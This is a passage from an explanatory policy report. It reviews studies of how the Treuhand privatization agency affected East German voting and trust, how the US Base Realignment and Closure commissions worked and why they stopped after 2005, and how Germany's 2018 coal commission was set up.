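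They studied the 1,438 municipalities outside Berlin in which the agency owned at least one firm, about a third of all those in East Germany. For each, they calculated the shares of these firms that the agency sold, liquidated and returned to former owners. It made only about 5% of its privatization decisions in 1990, so the December election that year could serve as the "before". In simplified form, their equation is:

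PDS vote share = β × share sold + γ × share liquidated + municipality effect + election effect + controls

The municipality effect accounts for fixed traits of a place, such as a long socialist tradition, and the election effect accounts for swings that occurred everywhere. β and γ have a separate value for each election. For 1994, β is how much more the PDS gained since 1990 in a municipality where the agency sold every firm than in one where it returned every firm. The controls allow trends to differ by state and municipality size.

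β for 1994 came to about 1.5 percentage points. Few places were at either extreme, so the researchers also give the effect of one standard deviation, a common measure of how much places differ. Here it equals a difference of 38 percentage points in the share of firms sold, and it added 0.58 points to the PDS vote. When they repeated the analysis for 112 districts, which are large enough to contain most commuting, one standard deviation of privatization added 0.63 points. The equivalent figures for liquidation were 0.48 points for municipalities and 0.34 for districts.

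These effects are small beside the party's rise of almost nine points, but the method can detect only differences between places. If the agency angered people across the whole East, including those whose town had lost nothing, the election effect would absorb that anger and β would not include it. The agency's total effect on the PDS vote could therefore have been much larger than the effect of local exposure that β measures.

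There is only imperfect evidence that places with more and less privatization were on the same path beforehand. In the main municipal analysis, their voting patterns already differed in the two earlier elections of 1990. In the regional elections that October, the gap was about 1.6 points, as large as the 1994 effect. That gap was no longer statistically significant once Hager and colleagues controlled for productivity, railways, farming, distance from the old border and the communist vote of 1933. The 1994 effect remained after they added those controls, which makes it more credible.

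Hager and colleagues think the backlash arose because people felt the sales unfairly benefited West Germans. Their main evidence is that sales to a firm's own managers had almost no effect on the PDS vote. Returning firms to former owners, if anything, reduced it. In surveys from 1994, 63% of East Germans agreed that West Germans had conquered the GDR in "colonial style", which also fits this view. But manager-owned firms were mostly small, and in a survey of 601 such buyouts, the new owners said their main goal was to keep the firm and its jobs alive. People may have welcomed the secure jobs more than the local ownership. The theory also has trouble explaining why liquidations raised the PDS vote about as much as sales did, since a liquidated firm had no western buyer to resent. Many East Germans did suspect the agency of closing firms to protect western competitors, but we can't tell from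 election results how much that suspicion mattered.

The researchers looked for an effect of corruption around Halle, where the head of the agency's branch had sold property cheaply to chosen buyers and taken more than 4.5 million marks in kickbacks. Privatization did not raise the PDS vote more there than elsewhere. The test is narrow because the agency made its decisions behind closed doors all over the East, so comparing eastern municipalities cannot measure how much the secrecy damaged trust in it. The result counts against local corruption as the cause of the backlash, but it doesn't rule out the secretive procedure as a cause.

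Job loss did not explain the backlash either. Former state firms in the average municipality lost 62.5% of their jobs between 1990 and 1994, and privatization had much the same effect in places above and below that average. In a separate survey analysis, people who became unemployed for the first time were no more likely to say they would vote for the PDS. The departure of voters for the West made no significant difference.

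By the 1998 federal election, the PDS had held on to its vote in the East but no longer did better where the agency had sold more firms. Hager and colleagues suggest, but do not test, that voters' attention had moved on. The agency had shut down in a televised event on December 31, 1994, and officials had given its successor a deliberately obscure name, the Federal Agency for Special Unification-Related Tasks. Resentment might also have spread evenly across the East by then, in which case their method would not detect it.

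### Trust among people who lost their jobs

Some residents can stay bitter even after their town's vote returns to normal. Kellermann looked at individuals, using the German Socio-Economic Panel, which interviews the same households every year. The survey had no question about who was to blame for a lost job, so she counted anyone who lived in East Germany from 1989 to 1994 and lost a job through a layoff or closure between July 1990 and December 1994. This group probably includes some people whose employer the agency never owned.

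She compared them with other East Germans, adjusting for age, sex, education, income, marital status and current unemployment. Those who had lost a job were 7 percentage points less likely to agree that people can generally be trusted. They were also about 3 points less likely to have a strong interest in politics, 2 points more likely to prefer a radical party and 3 points more likely to identify with no party. The trust question concerns other people, not the government, so the evidence of distrust toward politics is indirect.

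In *Trust we lost*, the journal version, Kellermann (2024) describes these differences as lasting up to 30 years after reunification. That span fits the questions about politics, which the panel survey included every year up to 2020. The survey measured trust only in 2003, 2008, 2013 and 2018, and the gap was statistically significant only in 2003 and 2008. The strongest supported claim about trust is therefore that it was still lower in 2008, 14 years after the agency closed. The gap in political interest was small in the 1990s and widened in the early 2000s. Kellermann suggests that by then, after another downturn and a new wave of departures, people had given up hope of catching up with the West.

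Losing a job might make anyone less trusting, whoever made the decision. To test whether the Treuhand years were different, Kellermann examined East Germans who lost jobs in the same ways between July 2000 and December 2004, long after the agency had closed. None of their differences from other East Germans was statistically significant, but the estimates are imprecise, and two resemble the earlier results. This later group was about 3 points less likely to have a strong interest in politics and 4 points more likely to identify with no party. They scored 2 points higher on trust. The comparison is weak evidence that the agency mattered, and later layoffs could have done similar damage.

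Her comparison with West Germans is more persuasive because it follows the same people before and after they lost a job between 1990 and 1994. After East Germans lost a job, their interest in politics fell by 0.05 on a four-point scale, and they became 3 percentage points more likely to identify with no party. Among West Germans, both measures moved slightly in the opposite direction, but those changes could be due to chance. East Germans who would lose their jobs two years later were not yet less interested in politics than others, so the agency's closures probably didn't just affect people who already disliked politics. This analysis covers only the first few years, and it can't include trust because the panel survey had no questions about it yet.

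Kellermann concludes that East Germans blamed politics because a public agency had taken their jobs, whereas West Germans could blame only an employer or the market. That is plausible, but unemployment was also new to East Germans. The GDR had guaranteed everyone work, and a layoff in 1992 came amid mass unemployment, so it may have been a harder blow than one in Hamburg that year or in Leipzig ten years later. Her comparisons cannot separate the effect of who made the decision from the effect of how hard the layoff hit. Separating them would require a group of East Germans who lost their jobs at the same time through a fairer procedure, and no such group existed.

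### Do the two studies conflict?

Hager and colleagues found an effect that did not depend on job losses and was gone within four years, while Kellermann found one that job losses caused and that lasted for decades. They mostly measured different things. Hager and colleagues studied how whole municipalities voted, depending on what the agency did with the local firms. Kellermann's result on trust concerns people who lost jobs, about a fifth of her sample, so a gap of 7 points among them would lower the overall average by only 1.4 points. That could easily go unnoticed in a town's election results. The two studies agree about the short run, because Kellermann too found no rise in support for radical parties just after people lost their jobs.

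The two studies do differ on how places voted in the long run. Kellermann also analyzed municipal results from 1994 to 2021. Where the agency's firms had shed jobs equal to 10% of the population, far-left parties did about 1.6 points better than in places without such losses, and she reports that this gap did not change significantly from one federal election to the next. Hager and colleagues compared each municipality with its own past, while Kellermann compared different municipalities, adjusting for their March 1990 votes and economic conditions. Her approach is more likely to mistake a long-standing difference, such as the left-wing habits of industrial towns, for an effect of the agency. Hager and colleagues therefore provide stronger evidence on whether the effect on voting lasted, but they have no data on trust, so Kellermann's evidence is better there.

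Neither study settles why people turned away, and Kellermann's explanation changed between drafts that used much the same data. *Trust we lost* (Kellermann, 2021) attributed the effects to nostalgia and disappointment with the transition "rather than financial grievances". The 2022 draft gave economic grievances as the main cause. It found stronger effects in higher-income households, which had more to lose, and among people who had been happy with the GDR's social security. The abstract of the journal version refers to "perceived political mismanagement". Someone who missed the GDR's social security might have missed the money, the sense of safety or the country itself, and the survey does not distinguish between these. The reason matters because compensation might have made up for lost income but could hardly have answered a complaint about how the agency behaved.

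### From left-wing to right-wing discontent

The political scientists Noah Schulz and Conrad Ziller tracked attitudes toward reunification through nine waves of a national survey between 1991 and 2023, which asked whether it had brought people in the East more advantages than disadvantages. AlphaGalileo's *Criticism of German Reunification Has Shifted Politically* reports that left-wing East Germans were considerably more skeptical than right-wing ones in 1991, but that the positions had reversed by 2023. On a scale from one to four, where higher scores are more favorable, people on the right averaged 2.37 that year and people on the left averaged 2.73.

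The reasons for the criticism changed as well. In the 1990s it was associated with a perception of social inequality, mainly on the left. From 2006, and especially since 2018, criticism on the right has been increasingly associated with opposition to immigration. Criticism was already higher at both ends of the political spectrum around 2000, so the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD), founded in 2013, did not start this shift. East Germans as a whole became more favorable, with their average score rising from 2.23 in 1991 to 2.71 in 2023. The question is about reunification in general, not just the agency, but the answers do not support the idea that anger from the early 1990s simply persisted.

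On September 6, 2026, the AfD won 43.8% of the vote in the eastern state of Saxony-Anhalt, more than double its share in 2021. The party won 39 of the 83 seats, three short of a majority, while the Christian Democrats fell from 37.1% to 17.2% of the vote (Cingari, *Could an AfD victory put Germany's economic recovery at risk?*, 2026). The AfD has nominated Ulrich Siegmund for state premier. The parliament is due to vote on December 8, and the outcome is open (MOZ, *Wahl in Sachsen-Anhalt*, 2026).

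The AfD's voters were concerned with issues other than the Treuhand. Xinhua's *World Insights* (2026), which relays data from the German broadcaster ARD, reports that they mostly endorsed the party's hard line on migration and approved of its opposition to sending weapons to Ukraine. The AfD came first in every age group, including voters too young to have been alive when the agency closed. It also leads national polls with 27%, so its appeal extends well beyond the places where the agency worked. AfD politicians nevertheless encourage people to see the result as a consequence of the Treuhand. Björn Höcke, one of the party's best-known figures, blamed the agency in a 2019 speech for the region's impoverishment.

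The research on the agency does not suggest that it increased support for the AfD either. In Kellermann's municipal analysis, the far left gained where the agency's firms had shed more jobs, while far-right parties did slightly worse, by about 0.4 points for job losses equal to 10% of the population.

The agency may still have contributed indirectly. Saxony-Anhalt has lost about a quarter of its population since reunification. In *How to Explain the AfD's Victory in Eastern Germany*, João Ferreira Dias cites an analysis of more than 1,400 eastern municipalities showing that the AfD did better where the population had shrunk over the long term. People left for many reasons, including the disappearance of their employers. Dias thinks such losses became a political memory that young voters have partly inherited and the AfD has combined with hostility to immigration, but he does not believe the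 agency caused the party's rise. The currency union, the loss of Soviet markets and the departure of Soviet garrisons hit the same region in the same few years, and nobody has worked out how much each contributed to the later decline.

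## How did the United States close military bases, and why did it stop?

The United States closed its surplus military bases in batches, whereas the Treuhand settled the fate of East German firms one at a time, in private talks. Five times between 1988 and 2005, a temporary commission reviewed the candidates, held hearings and put its choices on a single list that nobody could amend afterwards. Under this procedure, called Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC), a base could be closed or realigned, which meant moving some of its units or work elsewhere. In the first four rounds, the commissions recommended closing 98 major bases and hundreds of smaller sites, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Base Closures*. There has been no round since 2005.

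### The deadlock before 1988

For decades the secretary of defense decided which bases to close, and Congress treated the choice as a military matter. That changed in 1961, when Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's defense secretary, announced deep cuts. More than 700 bases closed over the next three years, according to *Running for Cover* (Brito 2010), a history of the base-closing procedure. Members of Congress protested that the Pentagon told them at the last moment, but they had no formal way to intervene. The Pentagon completed all but two of the 954 closures and other changes it announced during the 1960s.

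Members also suspected that presidents used closures to punish opponents. President Johnson had a reputation for closing Air Force bases in districts that had voted against him. President Nixon reportedly closed several bases in Massachusetts in 1973, after it became the only state to vote against him. In 1985 there were suggestions that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger had threatened members with closures if they opposed the president's budget. These reports were not proven, but a member who lost a base after opposing the president could not check the real reason, because one official made the choice and did not have to show how he had made it.

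Congress responded by making closures slower. In 1965 it passed a bill requiring 120 days' notice, which Johnson vetoed, and then a weaker one requiring 30 days for larger bases. After another wave of closure announcements following the Vietnam War, Congress passed much stricter rules, which became permanent in 1977. The Pentagon now had to tell Congress as soon as a base became a candidate for closure, study the effects on the budget, the local economy and the environment, and then wait. Representative Richard Armey, a Texas Republican, explained that the environmental study could take two years and cost more than $1 million, and that a citizens' group opposed to the closure could then sue to have the Pentagon redo it because it had overlooked something. The group could challenge the second version in the same way. No major base closed under these rules between 1977 and the reform of 1988.

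The law allowed closures, but it also let almost any determined legislator stop one. Members of Congress with bases in their districts or states protected each other's bases too, because the savings from any single closure were spread too thinly for voters to notice. By the mid-1980s, large budget deficits had made the surplus bases embarrassing, and members of both parties saw other uses for the money.

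Armey, a former economics professor with no base in his own district, proposed letting a commission choose which bases to close. His first attempt, in 1987, failed by 192 votes to 197. It would have let the defense secretary pick bases from the commission's list, and members feared favoritism. The 1988 version required the secretary to accept the whole list or none of it. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci also named the commissioners before the law gave them any power, so Congress knew who would draw up the list. That December, the commission recommended closing or realigning 145 bases. The House voted 381 to 43 against a resolution to reject the list.

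In early 1990 a new defense secretary, Richard Cheney, revived the old suspicion of partisanship when he acted without a commission and issued his own list of bases to close. Les Aspin, the Democrat who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, objected that the list included too many bases in Democratic districts and said that only another commission could produce a fair one. That November, Congress passed a law scheduling closure rounds for 1991, 1993 and 1995, all years without a federal election. An amended version of the law governed the 2005 round.

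### The procedure step by step

Under the 1990 law, each round of base closures went through seven steps. The dates and numbers for 1995 come from *The 1995 Process and Procedures* (1995), the Defense Base Closure and Realignment Commission's own account.

1. **Criteria.** The Pentagon published a plan of the forces it expected to need and the criteria it would use to choose bases. For the 1991 round it took public comments on a draft, made a few changes and gave Congress a month to reject the result. Four of the eight criteria concerned military value and had priority. The others covered the return on investment and the effects on the local economy, local infrastructure and the environment.
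2. **The Pentagon's list.** The Army, Navy and Air Force compared bases of the same kind, using data that officials had to certify as accurate. The defense secretary then sent the commission a list, which in 1995 affected 146 installations.
3. **An outside audit.** Congress's auditor, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reviewed how the Pentagon had chosen. In 1991 it found the Army's choices well supported, but the Navy's records were so poor that it could not check the relative value of Navy bases.
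4. **The commission's review.** The president appointed eight commissioners (nine in 2005), subject to Senate confirmation, and was supposed to consult the leaders of both parties in Congress about six of them. They held hearings, visited bases and could add or remove names. To change one of the secretary's choices, they had to find that he had "deviated substantially" from the force plan or the criteria.
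5. **The president's yes or no.** The president had two weeks to approve or disapprove the commission's list. A president who disapproved had to give reasons, and the commission could then revise the list once. If the president refused the revised list as well, the round ended with no closures. Every president approved the first list he received.
6. **Congress's 45 days.** Congress could reject the whole list within 45 days, but it could not amend it.
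7. **Closure.** The Pentagon had to begin the closures within two years and finish them within six.

The list took effect unless Congress rejected it, so the bases closed if Congress failed to act, as it often does. Many accounts wrongly say that Congress had to approve the list, even *Base Instincts* (2025), a detailed report by Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog that wants a new round. Rejecting a list required both houses to pass a resolution and the president to sign it. Since the president had just approved the list, opponents would probably have needed two-thirds of each house to override a veto. The list stood if either house declined to reject it, so the Senate had no need to vote after the House refused to reject the 1991 list.

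Opponents could not get a base off the list through the courts either. When the 1991 commission chose the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard for closure, Senator Arlen Specter of Pennsylvania joined a lawsuit and argued it before the Supreme Court himself. The challengers alleged that the commission had used improper criteria and met privately with the Navy. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), the court ruled unanimously that judges could not review the president's decision, even if the Pentagon or the commission had broken the procedural rules. The ruling made closures quicker and more certain, but it left communities without a remedy if the commission treated them unfairly.

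No single body clearly decided which bases to close. The commission came closest, because it wrote the final lists and nobody changed them afterwards. But it could act only in years that Congress had chosen, on a proposal from the Pentagon and with the president's consent. In 1988, some members of Congress objected that the arrangement meant abdicating their constitutional duties.

### Why members accepted the package rule

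Under a package rule, legislators must accept or reject a list of closures without amending it. An invented example shows why a legislator whose district could lose a base might agree to such a rule. Suppose 60 of 100 districts have a base, and 5 bases will close. Each closure costs its district $30 million and saves $100 million, which all 100 districts share equally.

Before anyone knows which bases are on the list, a district with a base has a 5 in 60 chance of losing $30 million, an expected loss of $2.5 million. The five closures save $500 million, and the district's share of that is $5 million. Its member accepts the procedure because the district gains on average. If each closure saved only $20 million, the district's share would fall to $1 million, and the member would reject the procedure.

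| Savings per closure | Each district's share | Expected loss of a district with a base | Its member's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $5 million | $2.5 million | Accept |
| $50 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million | Either |
| $40 million | $2 million | $2.5 million | Refuse |
| $20 million | $1 million | $2.5 million | Refuse |

If each closure saves $40 million, the country still gains, since the total savings of $200 million exceed the local losses of $150 million. Members with bases in their districts still reject the procedure, because their districts carry all the risk while the 40 districts without bases collect 40% of the savings. They hold 60 of the 100 votes, so they can block it. A package rule therefore doesn't guarantee that every worthwhile closure will happen. The savings must be well above the local losses, or the districts that lose must receive compensation.

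Once the list is out, five districts each stand to lose $25 million on balance and the other 95 each stand to gain $5 million, so the list easily passes a vote if members can't amend it. If they could, the members from the five losing districts would each try to remove their own base. Each removal would cost every other district $1 million in savings, which no voter would notice. Colleagues might therefore agree to it in return for support on another bill, and five such deals would leave no bases to close.

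The example also assumes that every base runs the same risk. With savings of $100 million per closure, a member whose base has more than a one in six chance of closing should refuse. Members behaved roughly this way, since those who expected to lose a base fought the original bill. Brito cites scholars who describe members as voting behind a "veil of ignorance", a term from philosophy for choosing rules before knowing whom they will hurt. He adds that the public may have known less about which bases would close than the members, who often had a fair idea of which ones were weak.

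Members of Congress cared about blame as well as money, and the procedure let them vote for savings in general and then fight the closure that hurt them. Senator Phil Gramm of Texas described the appeal at a hearing in 1985. He said he would lie down in front of the bulldozers until an aide dragged him away, and Texans would say that he "got whipped, but it was like the Alamo". Specter had voted for the 1990 law, yet his lawsuit earned him praise at home even though he lost. A procedure that lets legislators protest against a result they made possible is somewhat dishonest, but it gave people in base towns an advocate, which the East German miners never had.

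### What the hearings changed

The 1995 commission held 16 regional hearings, made 206 visits to bases and received more than 200,000 letters. It added 36 installations to those under review, published a notice to inform their communities, and held public hearings on each. At least one commissioner visited every major base on this longer list. All of this happened before the final vote, so it counts as voice, and the commission could act on what it heard.

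The commission made only small changes to the Pentagon's lists. In 1991 it spared four of the bases Cheney wanted to close, including Moody Air Force Base in Georgia, and recommended realigning two others instead of closing them. In 1993 it considered 70 additional bases but made few final changes to the Pentagon's choices. Critics of the 1991 round complained that the commission had too little time and too few experts of its own to examine the Pentagon's case fully. The chairman, James Courter, replied that the deadline was not a problem.

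The commission's best-known reversal of a Pentagon proposal came in 2005. The Pentagon had proposed closing the Navy's submarine base at New London, in Groton, Connecticut, which would have eliminated more than 8,000 jobs there. State and local officials challenged the Navy's estimates of the savings and of how many submarines the country would need. They also argued that the base benefited from having the submarine school and a submarine shipbuilder nearby. In August the commission voted to keep the base open, which the rules allowed only if it found that the Pentagon had departed substantially from its own plan or criteria.

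A reversal like this doesn't prove that a hearing persuaded anyone, since the commission's staff were checking the same figures. The published criteria probably mattered more than the chance to speak. Connecticut could test the Navy's reasons against them, whereas the miners at Bischofferode could not even see the sale papers. The criteria also discouraged appeals to sympathy, because job losses were only one of eight and ranked below military value, so a town with a weak military case had little chance.

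### How a president worked around the 1995 list

The Air Force had five large repair depots in 1995 and too little work for them. It proposed to keep all five and shrink each one. The commission decided instead to close two, at McClellan Air Force Base in Sacramento and Kelly Air Force Base in San Antonio. About 11,000 people worked at McClellan and 16,000 at Kelly. Both bases were in states with many electoral votes, and a presidential election was a year away.

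President Clinton could not remove the two depots from the list, and rejecting the whole list would have put the round at risk. He approved the list in July but announced that private contractors would take over much of the work at the same sites, which was called privatization in place. Clinton argued that California had already borne about half of the job losses in the three earlier rounds. In October 1996 he told workers at Kelly that for five more years the base would keep the jobs it would have had without the closure.

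Critics objected that this defeated the purpose of the closures. The commission had chosen the two depots to give the other three enough work, and leaving the work in Sacramento and San Antonio preserved the surplus capacity. Clinton said Congress would violate the closure law if it restricted privatization after accepting the list, while Representative James Hansen of Utah argued that the plan appeared illegal. GAO's findings at a Navy site in Louisville support the critics on cost. The Navy had expected privatization there to save $63.7 million over five years, but GAO estimated it would cost $48.6 million.

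Both bases closed in 2001, so Clinton had only delayed the closures. But he had shown that a president could accept a list and then soften it for favored places, which the package rule was meant to prevent. When Congress authorized the 2005 round, it allowed privatization in place only if the commission approved it as the cheapest method.

### Did politics still shape the lists?

The House voted on three of the first four lists. Schwalbe's *A Statistical Analysis of the House of Representatives Vote on Base Closures* compares the votes of members who had a major base on the list with those of members who did not. "Accept" here means voting against the resolution to reject the list.

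| Vote | Accept | Reject | Acceptance among members losing a base | Acceptance among other members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 381 | 43 | 62.5% | 90.9% |
| 1991 | 364 | 60 | 58.3% | 87.5% |
| 1995 | 345 | 75 | 61.9% | 83.1% |

Losing a base made members more likely to vote against the list, but most of those who lost one still accepted it. This is strong evidence that Congress saw the procedure as legitimate, but weaker evidence that the towns did, because members knew the list would survive however they voted, and some may have wanted to stay on good terms with colleagues. Neither these votes nor election results show whether shipyard workers trusted the government less ten years later, which is what Kellermann measured among East Germans.

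A fair procedure should also produce lists that don't favor one party. In 1991 Representative Patricia Schroeder, a Colorado Democrat, complained that 19 of the 21 major bases set to close were in Democratic districts. Schwalbe counts 17 Democratic districts and 7 Republican ones. Democrats held about three-fifths of House seats at the time, so their proportionate share would have been about 14 or 15 of the 24, and chance could explain the difference. In 1995 the split was 12 to 10.

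There is better reason to suspect that powerful committees had influence. In his 2003 dissertation, which Brito summarizes, Brian Kehl examined the bases that the commissions removed from the Pentagon's lists. Three of the four in 1991, eight of the nine in 1993 and all five in 1995 were in states with a senator on a committee that oversees or funds the military. Kehl also found that three California bases, including McClellan, disappeared from the 1993 list after someone leaked it to the *New York Times* and before the Pentagon submitted it.

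These counts need a comparison with the bases that stayed on the list, since senators from states with many bases tend to seek seats on those committees. Brito's claim that no member of the relevant committees ever lost a base in their district can't serve as that comparison because it is incorrect. Schroeder, a senior member of the House Armed Services Committee, lost Fitzsimons Army Medical Center in 1995. A statistical study by Marcia Whicker and Nicholas Giannatasio, which Schwalbe cites, found that a state's number of House members on three key committees was related to its closures in 1991 and 1993, but a state may have both influential members and bases worth keeping.

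*The Impact of Political Factors on Military Base Closures* (2011), by the economists Scott Beaulier, Joshua Hall and Allen Lynch, found no political influence on which bases closed in the 2005 round, though states had tried to influence the decisions. Texas set up a "BRAC Response Strike Force" of state and local officials, and Illinois spent $3 million on lobbying. A single round includes few major closures, so a statistical test could miss a favor done for one or two bases. Together, the studies suggest that politics affected some borderline choices in the 1990s but did not determine which bases closed overall.

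Some of the bargaining took place inside the Pentagon. According to David Sorenson of the Air War College, the heads of the services agreed in advance to take turns, with the Air Force losing the most bases in 1991, the Navy in 1993 and the Army in 1995. If he is right, the published criteria did not fully explain why each base closed when it did.

### Did voters punish members who lost a base?

Sorenson also wrote that there was no evidence of a closure costing even one member of Congress an election. Others often credit this finding to Schwalbe, who quotes it but then disputes it. Schwalbe names three House members who fought a closure in 1991, ran for re-election in 1992 and lost: Bill Alexander of Arkansas, James Jontz of Indiana and Chester Atkins of Massachusetts. He lists John Rhodes of Arizona, who lost Williams Air Force Base, as retired, but Rhodes also ran in 1992 and lost.

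It isn't clear that base closures caused any of these defeats. States had just redrawn their districts, and a scandal over overdrafts at the House bank hurt many members in 1992, including Alexander. Schwalbe concludes that voters tended to blame the process rather than their representative. He notes that of the 319 members who left the House after the three votes, only three had a base closed and then lost an election. This is weak evidence, because most of the 319 had no base on a closure list. A better test would compare the defeat rate of members who lost a base with that of similar members who did not.

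His other evidence is more useful. About four in five members who lost a base won re-election, and another researcher, David Hadwiger, found that challengers could not turn closures into a winning issue. The procedure seems to have protected legislators from most of the anger. Voters might have been just as angry at the Pentagon or at Washington in general, but the result of a House race would not show it.

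### Why the 2005 round was the last

The 2005 round cost far more than any before it. Taxpayers for Common Sense compares the rounds by net implementation cost, which is the one-time cost of carrying out the closures minus the savings during the same years. In 2024 dollars, the 2005 round cost a net $29 billion or so. None of the first four cost more than about $1.1 billion, and the 1991 round had saved $3.5 billion by the end of implementation.

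The main reason is that the Pentagon used the 2005 round to reorganize the military as well as to shrink it. Donald Rumsfeld, then defense secretary, wanted to transform the forces and make the services share facilities. The round included 765 minor actions, compared with at most 123 in any earlier round, and merged 26 installations into 12 joint bases. The commission had expected one-time costs of $21 billion, but by 2011 the Pentagon's estimate was $35.1 billion. New construction accounted for about $10 billion of the increase. The estimate for moving the Army's tank school from Fort Knox, Kentucky, to Fort Benning, Georgia, rose from $773 million to $1.69 billion, mostly because planners added buildings after the commission had approved the move.

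The higher costs seem to have had more to do with the Pentagon's aims than with the ranking of the selection criteria. In 2011 a senior official, Dorothy Robyn, told Congress that they were largely due to "deliberate decisions" to expand or improve facilities. Taxpayers for Common Sense blames a change in the law that put military value ahead of savings. That can't be the whole explanation, because military value also had priority in 1995, and that round had a net cost of less than $1 billion.

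The savings were also smaller than the Pentagon claimed. It said its 2005 proposals would save $47.8 billion over 20 years for $24.6 billion in one-time costs, but it counted the pay of troops who would only move to other bases. Without that pay, the commission calculated, the savings came to $18.6 billion, less than the cost. The commission still approved most of the proposals. They were so interconnected that its staff worried rejecting one would disrupt several others, so the commission had less freedom to correct the list than earlier commissions had.

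It is still unclear how much the five rounds save. The Pentagon has estimated $12 billion a year, but *Excess Military Infrastructure and the Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC) Process* (Tilghman 2025) reports that GAO audited this estimate in 2022 and thought it unlikely to still be valid. By 2020 the five rounds had cost $64.5 billion, about 50% more than the commissions had estimated. In terms of the worked example, members had less reason to accept the risk because they had learned that each closure might save much less than the Pentagon promised.

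The Pentagon's authority to run a round of base closures expired in 2006. It asked for authority for another in every budget request for fiscal years 2013 to 2018, and Congress refused each time. Senator James Inhofe of Oklahoma called the Trump administration's request "a bad idea" (Gould 2017, *Inhofe*), though a leading Democrat supported it. Congress then barred the Pentagon from spending any of its 2019 budget even on planning a round. The Pentagon had not asked again by May 2025.

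### The case for and against another round

Opponents of another round have reasons beyond the cost of the 2005 round. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *BRAC Logic*, Representative Rob Wittman of Virginia, then chairman of the House subcommittee on military readiness, argued that before closing bases, Congress needed to know how large the forces would be and which overseas bases the country required. A mistaken closure would be hard to reverse, because the United States seldom builds new bases. The newest, Schriever Space Force Base in Colorado, opened in 1985, according to *Hegseth calls for pitch-off for America's next base* (Novelly, 2026). Many members of Congress also fear for local economies, and some worry that voters would punish them merely for starting a round.

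The strongest argument for a new round comes from Anthony Principi, who chaired the 2005 commission. He warned in 2015 that closures would continue without one, as a kind of "stealth" BRAC. Tight budgets forced the Pentagon to cut personnel, spend less on training, operations and maintenance, and delay modernization. These cuts hurt the towns around the bases, which were "helpless to counter the Pentagon's decisions". A commission would at least give the towns published reasons and an independent body to make their case to.

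Principi had an interest in defending the procedure he had run, but the towns' own lobby agreed with him. Representative Adam Smith of Washington told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Association of Defense Communities had urged Congress to authorize a round, and that its members preferred one to "death by a thousand cuts". That preference makes sense if most towns expect to keep their bases, because a round would impose large losses on a few towns, while gradual cuts hurt many and give none of them a hearing. The towns most likely to lose a base might well disagree with their association.

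Events in 2026 support part of the warning. *Draft defense bill would halt cuts, closures of military health facilities* (Kime, 2026) reports that House members tried to stop the Pentagon from closing military hospitals and clinics or cutting their services. The Pentagon was making these reductions without a commission, and Congress was trying to block them by law, much as it had in the 1970s. The readiness subcommittee's part of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* proposes no new round of base closures. Its section on closures only provides money for the account that pays for past rounds. Some of that work is still unfinished. In 2023, the Pentagon had yet to dispose of land at 42 closed bases.

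The Pentagon has asked for power to sell military property directly and rent back what it still needs, according to *DOW Submits Legislative Proposal to Sell Military Property to Fund Golden Dome* (Bennet, 2026). It would spend the proceeds on missile defense, new barracks and other priorities. The defense secretary would certify that each sale served the country and notify the defense committees in Congress at least 14 days beforehand. Towns would have far less time to respond than in 1995, when four months passed between the Pentagon's list and the commission's report.

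## Did coal phase-out commissions settle the conflict?

While the American base commissions judged each base against published criteria, Germany set up a stakeholder commission for coal in 2018. This is a temporary body of organized interests, experts and affected regions that negotiates a closure plan. The members agreed almost unanimously on how to end coal power. This largely settled whether Germany would give up coal, but people kept fighting over when and on what terms, and the government was still reviewing the dates in late 2026. Canada and the Czech Republic set up coal commissions at about the same time, with different tasks and quite different results.

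### The stalemate before 2018

Much of the fight was about lignite, a soft brown coal that power stations burn near the mine and that harms the climate more than hard coal. Germany's two largest lignite areas are Lusatia in the East and the Rhenish district west of Cologne. In 2015 the economics minister, Sigmar Gabriel, proposed a levy on emissions from the oldest coal plants. He dropped it after miners protested and coal states resisted, and the government instead paid the owners of some lignite plants to hold them in reserve. Coal Transitions' *Overcoming political stalemates* (2023), a summary of research by Christian Hauenstein and colleagues, describes a deadlock in which coal companies, unions, energy-intensive industries and politicians from mining regions tried to stop any policy that reduced coal use.

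*Coal Phase-Out in Germany* (Ngo Thuy, 2022) traces the idea of a commission to the government's climate plan of November 2016. Conservatives and Social Democrats wrote it into their coalition agreement in February 2018, and the commission began work that June. The government asked it to propose an end date for coal power, a path to that date, ways for the energy sector to meet its 2030 climate target, and new jobs for the mining regions. Its official name, the Commission on Growth, Structural Change and Employment, did not mention coal. None of the governing parties supported an early exit, according to *The German Coal Commission* (Reitzenstein and Popp, 2019).

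### Who had a seat

The federal ministries drew up lists of the people they considered most important and then negotiated with each other until 31 names remained. Three of these were members of parliament, who could speak but not vote. Ngo Thuy groups the other 28 by the interests they represented:

| Group | Votes |
|---|---|
| Coal regions (local officials and residents) | 7 |
| Business and industry | 5 |
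| Science | 5 |
| Energy industry associations | 4 |
| Environmental groups | 3 |
| Trade unions | 3 |
| Federal employment agency | 1 |

Radtke and David (2024), in *How Germany is phasing out lignite*, classify the members differently. They count only four regional representatives and list separately the former premiers of Brandenburg and Saxony, who were two of the commission's four chairs. They also note that 15 members had party affiliations, and they conclude that most members put economic interests first.

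Some people with a lot at stake had no seat. The large power companies appeared only as guests, though the energy associations could speak for them. A commission made up of interest groups also easily overlooks people who don't belong to one. Young people had no representative, and Reitzenstein and Popp observe that they became the most vocal opponents of the result. Nobody represented taxpayers as such, although they would pay most of the bill. Women held fewer than 30% of the seats, according to Coal Transitions' *Comparing coal commissions* (2022).

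### How the members bargained

The commission held ten full meetings and made three visits to coal regions between June 2018 and January 2019. It spent the first eight of the 13 sessions on expert hearings and trips, which left little time to draft its reports. Up to 120 people attended a meeting, because members brought assistants and the federal and state governments sent observers. Two working groups prepared the text, one on energy and climate and one on regional development. The four chairs had the final say over the drafts and also met privately at the chancellery with ministers, state premiers and Chancellor Angela Merkel.

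Outside events shifted bargaining power during the negotiations. In the fall of 2018, RWE, the power company that runs the Rhenish mines, prepared to clear the Hambach Forest to expand a mine. Thousands of people protested, and Reitzenstein and Popp think this strengthened the environmental groups' position. Three eastern states faced elections in 2019, and their governments feared large gains for the far-right AfD, which helped them argue for more money. Environmental groups wanted an agreement before the UN climate conference in December 2018, but the state governments held out and the deadline passed.

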